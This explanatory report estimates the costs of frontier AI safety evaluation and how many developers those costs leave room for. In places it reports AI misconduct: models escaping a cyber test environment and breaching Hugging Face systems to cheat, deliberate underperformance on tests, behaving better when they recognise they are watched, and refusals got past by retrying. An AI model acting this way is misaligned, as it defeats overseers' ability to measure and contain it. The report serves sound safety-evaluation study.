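# What AI safety evaluation costs, and how many frontier developers it leaves room for

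## What is safety evaluation, and which of its costs are fixed?

Safety evaluation is the testing that AI companies, governments and independent organisations do to learn whether an AI model, or the company that makes it, poses serious risks. Most of it concerns general-purpose models. These can write software, answer questions about biology and complete long computer tasks with little supervision, so they may also be able to help someone break into a network or make a weapon. The main forms of evaluation are dangerous-capability evaluations, red-teaming and third-party audits. Some costs arise once and others recur with every new model, and the balance between them affects which companies can most easily afford evaluation.

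*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the state of the art, and a frontier developer as a company that produces such a model.

### What the testers do, and when

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as mounting a cyberattack. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, a skill counts only if it meaningfully reduces an obstacle between a person and a realistic way of doing harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment makes little difference to an ordinary person, who has no centrifuges, but it might make more difference to a state that already has nuclear engineers and a civilian programme. Testers therefore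 have to specify who would use the model and what that user still lacks, which makes a good test much harder to design than a quiz.

One such test is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network on which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack unaided. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with some access to the network. Testers count the steps it completes within 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and they usually average ten runs. The network has no active defenders, so a high score may overstate how well the model would do against a well-guarded company.

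Developers' safety policies typically provide for evaluation during training, before deployment and after it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' published policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an association of AI developers, warns that a benchmark may be uninformative before fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a raw model for use. Much of the useful work therefore has to wait until shortly before release, when a delay is most expensive. Developers also have to pay for secure containment, because a model can do harm before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat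 on the test. CSIS discusses the incident at length.

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a model or its safeguards fail. A capability test measures the most a model can do, while red-teamers look for ways around the refusals, filters and monitoring that should keep people from misusing that ability. In one example from the AISI work, this took very little effort. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, sometimes refused cybersecurity tasks, mostly ones that involved taking software apart to see how it works, and the testers got past the refusals by retrying the tasks a few times. Most red-teaming takes more skill, and the Frontier Model Forum groups expert-led red-teaming with the slow methods that need people throughout.

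Red-teamers can attack a model's safeguards only once the safeguards exist, so this work happens late in development and continues after release as people find new tricks. The release date matters much more for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. AISI points out that the developer of such a model cannot withdraw it, monitor its use or ban a user, and that people with the weights can often reverse its refusal training. If red-teamers find a flaw after release, the developer cannot fix it in the copies people have already downloaded.

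A third-party audit is an outside body's check of a developer's safety claims, systems and practices, using non-public information. The closest existing example is the testing of unreleased models by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release. A full audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, would also examine how well the company protects its weights from theft, which systems it uses internally but does not sell, and who decides that a model is safe enough to release. The auditors would read governance records and interview staff.

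That kind of audit is ongoing rather than a single step between training and release, because a finding about a fast-changing system can become misleading within days or weeks. It includes deep reviews of slow-changing things such as governance, with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Deeper audits cost more, and Brundage and colleagues grade depth on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.

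The three forms overlap. An auditor may repeat a developer's capability tests, and a red-team exercise may reveal a capability that nobody had measured. For estimating costs, the label on a piece of work matters less than whether someone has to redo it for the next model.

### Fixed, marginal and sunk costs

A fixed cost stays the same however many models a developer tests, while a marginal cost is the extra cost of testing one more. For "The Last Ones", the fixed cost is the experts' work to design the network, plant its vulnerabilities and arrange them into a chain of attack. The marginal cost is only the tokens the model uses in each run. At advertised prices, AISI puts a full 100-million-token run at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

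A sunk cost is money already spent that nobody can get back. A fixed cost may or may not be sunk. Next year's salaries for an evaluation team are fixed because they do not vary with the number of models, but the company could still avoid them by closing the team. Last year's spending on a test that only this company can use is sunk. A manager deciding whether to test one more model should ignore that spending and consider only what the extra test will cost. A company deciding whether to become a frontier developer has not yet spent anything on such tests, so their full cost is part of the cost of entry.

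Let B be a developer's fixed evaluation cost for a year, m the number of models it tests in that year, and r the marginal cost of each. Then

average cost per model = B/m + r

Suppose, for illustration, that B is $30 million and r is $2 million. A developer that releases one model a year pays 30/1 + 2 = $32 million to evaluate it, while a developer that releases ten pays 30/10 + 2 = $5 million per model. The second developer spends more in total, $50 million against $32 million, but has ten products from which to recover the money.

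So developers with many releases pay less per model, and that advantage comes entirely from B. The two companies' costs differ by $27 million per model, and r doesn't contribute to the difference because both pay the same $2 million each time. Cheaper test runs would save both companies money without narrowing the gap. Only reducing B, or sharing it among several companies, would narrow it.

Release schedules differ by roughly this much. According to the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI released at least seven models between late January and late April 2026, while Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, released two. If neither had released anything else all year, evaluation would cost about $6.3 million per model for OpenAI and $17 million for Moonshot, using the illustrative figures.

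Those seven include GPT-5.4 mini and nano, small versions of a larger model. The formula wrongly treats every model as equally expensive to test. A developer can often clear a weaker model by showing that it scores consistently below one already judged safe, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. A strong new model may need the slow methods, up to an experiment in which novices attempt a simulated attack with and without its help. The true r is therefore low for a minor release and high for a flagship. This probably helps prolific developers further, since many of their releases are minor, but it also means that the work of testing doesn't rise in proportion to the number of releases.

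B is also less fixed than its name suggests. As models improve, tests have to be replaced, because a test that every model passes can no longer be used to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that benchmarks meant to stay hard for years were becoming too easy within months. B is counted by the year because a developer has to repeat part of its spending on tests each year.

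### Who is at the frontier in December 2026?

The number of companies that face these costs depends on how broadly "frontier developer" is defined. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with dozens of Chinese companies building competitive models behind them.

If frontier developers are defined politically, as the companies that signed the White House's voluntary safety accord in September 2026, there are six, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Executives from all six appear in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). All six companies are American, and one of them, Nvidia, is chiefly a chipmaker.

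The one-year definition ignores nationality and asks only for performance, and it gives at least nine.

| Rule for counting | Developers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Competing for the best model | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 |
| Signed the White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | 6 |
| Within about a year of the best models, clearer cases | Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot, OpenAI, SpaceX, Z.ai | 9 |
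| The same, with two doubtful cases | The nine above, plus Alibaba and Xiaomi | 11 |

The case for including the Chinese open-weight developers is that they are not far behind the frontier. In July 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on narrow, single-skill tasks, and a closed model less than seven months older on "The Last Ones". These results cover only cybersecurity, and AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

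Broader measures give similar results. Epoch AI estimates that the open-weight lag has averaged four months since January 2026. Its longer comparison of Chinese with American models, which starts in 2023, found an average lag of seven months and a range of 4 to 14. The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures the lag from the date a closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A one-year limit would include both companies, a six-month limit would include Amazon by about a week, and a three-month limit would exclude Moonshot by about two days. The comparison leaves out private models, so open-weight models may be further behind what the leading companies have in-house.

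The choice of test also affects which developers count as frontier. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, replaced several of the tests in its index in October, and the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one went from 3 points to 12. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) had counted six developers with a model above 50 points, up from two in early June. The six included Moonshot and Z.ai but not Google, which is a reason to be wary of a count from a single index in a single month.

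Alibaba and Xiaomi are harder to place. Alibaba's best model in April scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so Alibaba was inside the line at the time. By December, that score alone would no longer keep it there. Xiaomi had a model that scored 46 points in October, when the top five scored between 54 and 58, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, but a gap in points doesn't convert directly into months. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, scored about 25 on the same scale and is plainly outside the line.

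Developers can also be at the frontier without paying for evaluation. Six of the nine clearer cases were on METR's list of twelve companies that had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025. The other three, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, were not. A company without a published policy may still test its models. Brundage and colleagues warn that if participation is uneven, developers that pay for audits may lose ground to those that do not.

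Does safety evaluation cost enough to limit how many developers can stay at the frontier? If so, would a frontier with fewer developers be safer?

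## What does it cost to build a dangerous-capability evaluation?

Building tests is part of B, the fixed cost that favours developers with many releases. Evaluators rarely publish what a test cost them, but some publish how many people took part and for how long, and a few prices are public. A rough estimate from these figures is that a demanding test costs between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars to build, and that testers have to replace much of it after about a year.

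### From a threat to a set of tasks

Building a test starts with threat modelling, in which specialists work out how an attack could happen and what currently prevents it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they use past cases to identify bottlenecks, the barriers they would be most worried to see an AI model remove. For a biological weapon, one bottleneck might be laboratory skill. Each threat needs its own test, because a model needs different abilities to help someone build a weapon than to help someone steal one.

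The money at this stage pays for specialists' time. If ten specialists each spent two weeks on a threat model, at an illustrative $100 an hour, the work would cost $80,000. A mistake can lead to damage far greater than that, because an AI model that fails a test of the wrong bottleneck may still help an attacker in a way nobody tested.

Specialists then write the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection that the American nonprofit METR uses to track what AI models can do by themselves. It had 170 tasks, from one-second questions to software projects that take a person 30 hours. Models can't yet take over the task writing. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable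 Tasks* (2026).

One of the few published sums for a named test is a $70,000 grant for FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Funders* dates the grant to March 2025. FrontierMath doesn't test for a dangerous capability, and the grant may have paid for only part of the work.

In cybersecurity, the materials for a test can cost more than the labour. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a request to EquiStamp, a company that tests AI models, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws, known as zero-day vulnerabilities. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said his team would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. At those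 prices, the vulnerabilities for a test with 20 tasks, each using a different one, would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the work of building the test.

One frontier developer told Canal that its model could find new vulnerabilities on the open internet. That is plausible, as METR now counts finding new exploits among what AI systems can do. This approach would save the purchase price, but the model would be searching for flaws in software that people are using. A flaw that one model found unaided may also be too easy to test the next one well.

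### Environments and scoring

Testers need somewhere for the model to act, such as a simulated company network, and a way to stop it from acting anywhere else. Some of the software is free, so a new developer doesn't have to build this part from nothing. AISI gives away Inspect, a set of tools for running evaluations, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June announced the open-source release of Hawk, a platform for running evaluations in the cloud at very large scale.

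Secure containment is harder to get for free, as OpenAI's escaped models showed in July. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter containment and monitoring would all help but would not solve the underlying problem of confining something much smarter than its makers.

The scoring also takes work to design, because a model should pass only if it has the ability being tested. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of PaperBench, in which models try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Its marking scheme has 8,316 criteria, or more than 400 per paper. In a different benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline customer-service tasks. A safety test with that fault might lead a developer to restrict a harmless model.

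Testers also have to find out why a model failed. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model may score low because it lacks the ability, refused, or deliberately underperformed. To deal with refusals, developers keep versions of their models with fewer safety restrictions, solely for testing. Detecting deliberate underperformance takes further checks, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes improvements to the automated monitors METR uses for this. All of this takes skilled labour, which has no list price.

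### Human baselines

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Without one, it is hard to tell from a score of 60% on a hacking test whether the model is as capable as a professional or a beginner. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average.

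METR's 2024 tax filing gives some idea of what such people cost. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which reproduces figures from the filing, lists six METR technical staff who earned between $145,000 and $244,000. A salary of $200,000 for 2,000 hours is $100 an hour. At that rate, the 2,529 hours would have cost about $250,000, though METR often uses contractors, who may charge more or less.

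RE-Bench, another METR test, has seven machine-learning research problems. It matters for safety because a model that could do AI research might speed up the development of more dangerous models. According to Hugging Face, its human baseline comes from 71 attempts by experts, each limited to eight hours and using one to six H100 chips, a type of AI processor. The attempts took at most 568 hours, or about $57,000 of expert time at $100 an hour. At Hugging Face's rate of $2.50 per chip-hour, the chips would have added only $1,400 to $8,500.

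Human baselines get expensive when tasks are long, and failed attempts add to the cost. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, and METR counts only successful attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. Testers who want three usable times therefore need to pay for about six attempts. The figures below illustrate the cost at $100 an hour, assuming that failed attempts take as long as successful ones.

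| Length of task for a person | One attempt | Three successful attempts, if half fail |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $800 | $4,800 |
| 40 hours (a working week) | $4,000 | $24,000 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | $16,700 | $100,200 |

It isn't surprising, then, that METR often doesn't measure how long its tasks take people. When it expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

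ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much this matters. METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes people) that the model completes half the time. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but changed the estimated speed of progress by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Patchy baselines may therefore be good enough for tracking a trend, but safety policies usually depend on whether a model has crossed a particular line, and an error in the horizon itself could change that result.

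The choice of people to compare a model with also affects the result. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's code as its maintainers did. The same model might look superhuman or slow, depending on which group it is compared with. For a safety test, the right comparison depends on the threat model, and the most relevant people may be the hardest to hire.

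### Biology uplift trials

An uplift trial compares what people achieve with and without a model's help, so it needs many participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters.

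Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions, for a combined total of about 22,600 hours, nine times the total for METR's baselines. They received hourly pay and a completion bonus. At an illustrative $25 an hour, the hourly pay alone would come to about $570,000. The researchers also needed a biosafety laboratory, cells and reagents, DNA sequencing, and staff to assess samples without knowing which group each came from. The total was probably above $1 million.

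Even so, the trial was too small. Only 5.2% of the people with models completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of those without, and the difference could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with a model, and the two constants set the risk of a false alarm at 5% and of a missed effect at 10%. With the planned rates, n is about 72, close to the 75 or so that Hong and colleagues aimed for. If models doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, however, n would be about 350. A trial of 700 people on the same schedule would cost about $2.6 million in pay, again at $25 an hour.

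When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that using the models made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for novices using models from mid-2025, but it doesn't show whether the models helped at all.

A trial run entirely on computers is much cheaper. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used ten people without scientific backgrounds over two months, and another 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience. But such a trial can't measure hands-on skill, where Hong and colleagues found models' high benchmark scores to be a poor guide. Participants in both groups of their study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

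### What evaluators' budgets add

Another way to estimate the fixed cost is to look at the budgets of organisations that build tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), reported in July that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Dividing £66 million by 30 gives £2.2 million per model.

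That figure isn't the cost of testing a model, let alone building a test. The £66 million is for one year, while the 30 models are a running total. AISI also studies how to align and control AI systems, briefs policymakers and supports outside researchers with more than £15 million in grants. At an illustrative £150,000 each per year, 100 technical staff would cost £15 million, less than a quarter of the budget, and many of them do research.

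METR is smaller, and its filing shows that it spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on pay, and received $13.6 million, nearly all from donations. If METR had spent all $8.2 million on the 170 tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, each would have cost about $48,000. The real figure is probably lower, since METR also ran the tests, did other research and advised on policy. Its work has since broadened, and its report for March to June covers a risk assessment of four companies, surveys, economic modelling, and a researcher's attempt to disable Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company.

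These budgets can also understate costs. METR's expenses leave out the large numbers of free tokens it uses from AI companies, and the AI Security Institute's budget leaves out its priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. Both omissions affect the cost of running tests more than the cost of building them.

If the baselines that Kwa and colleagues used cost an illustrative $250,000, they would come to about 3% of the $8 million or so that METR spent in 2024. Most of the cost of an evaluation programme is therefore likely to be a permanent team that can decide what to test, build the tests and interpret the results. A developer could have such a team for about what METR spends, or spend several times as much to cover more threats. An illustrative B of $30 million a year lies between METR's budget and AISI's.

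### How long does a test stay useful?

A test can stop being useful in several ways. The best-studied is saturation, when the leading models all score about the same, close to the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the 60 text benchmarks it examined were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be. It measured saturation by comparing the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models' scores with the gap that chance could produce.

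Their exact share is less certain than the general pattern. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the study treated a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100, which makes scores harder to tell apart. With the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% remained in the same one of five saturation bands. Most of the 60 are also general benchmarks, so the study is only an indirect guide to how long safety tests stay useful.

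For tests made of long tasks, the life can be estimated from the speed of progress. If models' time horizon doubles every d months, the best model has a horizon of h, and the longest tasks take people T, then

useful life ≈ d × log₂(T/h)

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and most of the tasks that mattered for METR's estimates took people eight hours or less. The horizon could therefore double just over twice before reaching eight hours. That gives the tasks a useful life of 15 months if the horizon doubles about every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues found, or eight and a half months if it doubles every four, as Newsroom America reports.

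METR's experience fits the faster pace. It published its original results in March 2025 and a larger set of tasks in January 2026. METR's winter report described even that set as "now nearly saturated", and in November METR added much longer tasks. A reasonable estimate is that a demanding test of this type stays useful for about a year, with a range of perhaps six to 15 months. Slow construction shortens that period, because models keep improving while testers write the tasks. At the faster pace, one and a half doublings would occur during six months of work.

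The replacement also tends to cost more than the original. With a four-month doubling time, testers need tasks eight times as long each year to keep the same headroom. Timing three successful human attempts at an eight-hour task would cost $4,800 on the assumptions above. A year later, the equivalent task would take 64 hours, and timing three successful attempts would cost $38,400.

Cheaper designs may slow that increase. In MirrorCode, which METR built with Epoch AI, models must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. Evaluators can presumably check the answer against the original program, which saves a lot of work. But this approach suits tasks with clear right answers, where models are already strong. Testing judgement, or the ability to deceive an opponent, still requires people.

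The biology trial should remain useful for longer. Because so few participants finished the core tasks, better models have plenty of room to raise the success rate. The protocol can be reused, but its results date quickly because companies release new models so often. Two of the three companies did so before the trial ended. Repeating the trial would require new participants.

Tests can also leak into training data, and models then learn the answers. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark. The usual defence is to keep some tasks secret, which means writing more of them. Hugging Face reports that seven of 17 benchmarks for AI agents kept no tasks secret. Akhtar and colleagues found that secrecy made no clear difference to saturation, while having experts choose the questions helped. But only four of their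 60 benchmarks were private, which makes this weak evidence against secrecy.

It is harder to stop models from recognising tests. According to the METR winter report, AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them, and they behave better as a result. This undermines tests of how a model chooses to behave more than tests of what it can do, although a model that recognises a capability test could also hide its abilities. METR suggests highly realistic simulations but isn't sure they are feasible. If they are, they will probably cost more to build than today's environments.

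A test that is no longer useful for frontier models can still help to clear weaker ones, so developers some months behind the frontier can use each test for longer. Suppose a test lasts nine months at the frontier and 14 months for a developer five months behind. If both pay the same price, the developer that is behind pays about 36% less per year of use. The saving is smaller if the questions leak in the meantime, and it depends on that developer being able to get the test.

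## What does it cost to test one more model?

Once a test exists, running it on another model takes computing power, some staff time and, for red-teaming, people to attack the safeguards. Their combined cost is the marginal cost, r. Automated tests are easier to price because AI companies charge by the token and several research groups have published what they spent. One pass through a benchmark usually costs between a few dollars and $10,000. The cost rises when testers repeat the runs and give models enough tokens to finish long tasks.

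### What one pass costs

The most detailed public accounts of this cost come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs AI agents through a shared set of tests. An agent is a model combined with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 per run and $4,400 per model. None of the benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, but safety tests made of long computer tasks use tokens in much the same way.

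Costs vary widely around that average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analysed 242 evaluations from the leaderboard, which together cost about $46,000. On a set of 50 software tasks, the median evaluation cost $163 and the most expensive $1,600. A single task in that set cost 8 cents with DeepSeek R1 and $32 with Claude Opus 4.1. On GAIA, a test of general assistance, one evaluation cost $2,829.

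Spending more doesn't reliably produce a higher score. Hugging Face compares two agents on a web-navigation test, where one scored 40% for $1,577 and the other scored 42% for $171. Kapoor and colleagues found that telling a model to reason for longer lowered its accuracy in most of their comparisons. A tester looking for a model's best performance therefore can't rely on the most expensive setting and may have to try several. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has five effort settings. On Artificial Analysis's index, it wrote 13.1 million tokens at the lowest setting and 143.7 million at the highest (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

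Some of the money is wasted. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for their runs of one airline customer-service agent when they found that test data had leaked into it, and they threw out all the results for that agent.

PaperBench costs more because a model can spend up to 12 hours reproducing each of 20 papers. *PaperBench* (2025) estimated $400 per paper for OpenAI's o1, or $8,000 for all 20, plus $66 per paper for a second model to grade the work. Hugging Face puts the whole evaluation at about $9,500. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade each paper. At an assumed $100 an hour and 20 hours per paper, their grading would cost $40,000 per evaluation. Using o1 as the grader would have cost $830 per paper and been barely more accurate, scoring 0.84 against human grades compared with 0.83 for the $66 model.

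A year later PaperBench was cheaper to run, at least with inexpensive models. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports $832 for a full evaluation with GPT-5.4 as the grader. That figure probably covers only the grading, because the most expensive agent in the comparison cost about $55 per paper, or $1,100 for all 20 papers. Grading and that agent together would cost less than $2,000, excluding processor rental.

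Flagship models, by contrast, have become more expensive to test. A full run of Artificial Analysis' index cost $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, its successor at the top of the range, according to The Decoder.

Developers also pay to test each release more than once, because they test unfinished versions along the way. Hugging Face gives the extreme case of Pythia, a family of small research models with 2,464 saved versions, where testing every version could cost more than training did. Frontier developers presumably test far fewer, but AISI alone tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026).

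### How many repeats are enough?

Most of these prices are for a single attempt at each task, and models don't behave the same way every time. Hugging Face reports that an agent's score on one customer-service benchmark fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. If the agent had had the same 60% chance of success on every task, it would have passed only 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, of them all eight times. So it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others, which a single run couldn't have shown.

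Running HAL eight times would raise the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. Few testers run tests that many times. Artificial Analysis runs four of the nine tests in its current index once, three of them three times and two of them five times, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times in each condition.

A safety tester often has the opposite worry from a business. A business wants to know whether an agent succeeds every time, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, then

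chance of seeing at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, eight attempts reveal the ability only 34% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it takes 59 attempts, which is affordable for short tasks but expensive for long ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 per run at a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in one of AISI's cyber suites would cost about $3,600, and 59 attempts at each would cost about $42,000.

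Extra runs also have limits as a way of buying certainty. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied 22 agent benchmarks to find out which conclusions their results can support. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, their measure of reliability is in essence

reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_task/n + V_scaffold/s + V_rest/(n × s))

where n is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. V_model measures how much the models really differ. V_task and V_scaffold measure how much their relative performance shifts from one task or scaffold to another, and V_rest is the remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain n but does nothing to V_scaffold/s. For the benchmarks in the study, even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1.

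The benchmarks ranked particular pairings of model and scaffold with reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, but ranked the underlying models with reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84. People who misuse a model can choose their own scaffold, so a developer may learn more from trying a second scaffold than from running another hundred tasks. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75, and that better allocation could cut costs by up to 83%. Those savings apply to ranking models across varied work, and a developer that needs to know whether one model can carry out one type of attack can't substitute a mixture of other tests.

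### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Older tests consist of questions with short answers, and researchers have found that most of the questions are unnecessary. According to Hugging Face, researchers cut a 14,000-question test to 100 questions with an error of about 2%, and a larger collection of tests gave nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing. This works because most of the differences between models show up in a small share of the questions.

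Agent tests are harder to shorten. They usually have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, each task takes a long run whose result depends partly on luck, and changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. If an agent has probability p of solving a task, the information the task gives about its ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and less than 0.05 at 5%.

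The filter removed 44% to 70% of tasks, which Hugging Face describes as a 2 to 3.5-fold saving. The best selection method in each trial still ranked at least 90% of pairs of agents correctly on average. The shortened tests were much worse at predicting actual scores. They explained 90% of the variation under the easiest conditions but 54% under the hardest.

That may not matter for a leaderboard, but a safety policy with a fixed threshold depends on the score itself. The filter also discards tasks that hardly any earlier agent could do, which is where a new dangerous capability would probably show up first. Ndzomga recommends reserving full runs for major jumps in capability, among other occasions. The savings would then come mostly from minor releases, which were already the cheapest to test.

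Tests in which the agent has to train other models are even harder to shorten. Hugging Face found no general method for shortening them, and estimates that one pass through MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, costs about $5,500.

### Capability depends on the token budget

Testers have to decide when to stop a run. Until late 2025 the choice made little difference, because models that hadn't solved a task early tended to get stuck. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, describes capability as a curve that rises with the token budget, so a score from a single budget is only one point on it. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's cyber suite needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. No model finished "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million.

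In the cyber suite, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so the last few percentage points are very expensive. For example, if going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds three points, the next three take another 10 million tokens and the three after that another 20 million.

A low token budget can therefore make a model look much less capable than it is. At the frontier, the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time rose from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The measured trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget. Newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so a developer that keeps the same limit from one release to the next will underestimate each new model by more than the last.

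Not every test needs a large budget, though. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity and measured how much the models improved with larger budgets than testers typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
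| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Extra tokens raised scores only a little on the two software tests, partly because testers already run them with large budgets. On the medical test, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a developer could stop there without missing much. Cybersecurity testing is more expensive, because all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on the cyber suite were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an exploit. If so, some of the tests that matter most for safety will be among the most expensive to run.

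There are ways to avoid paying for the whole curve. One measure, which AISI credits to the security company Irregular, is the cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

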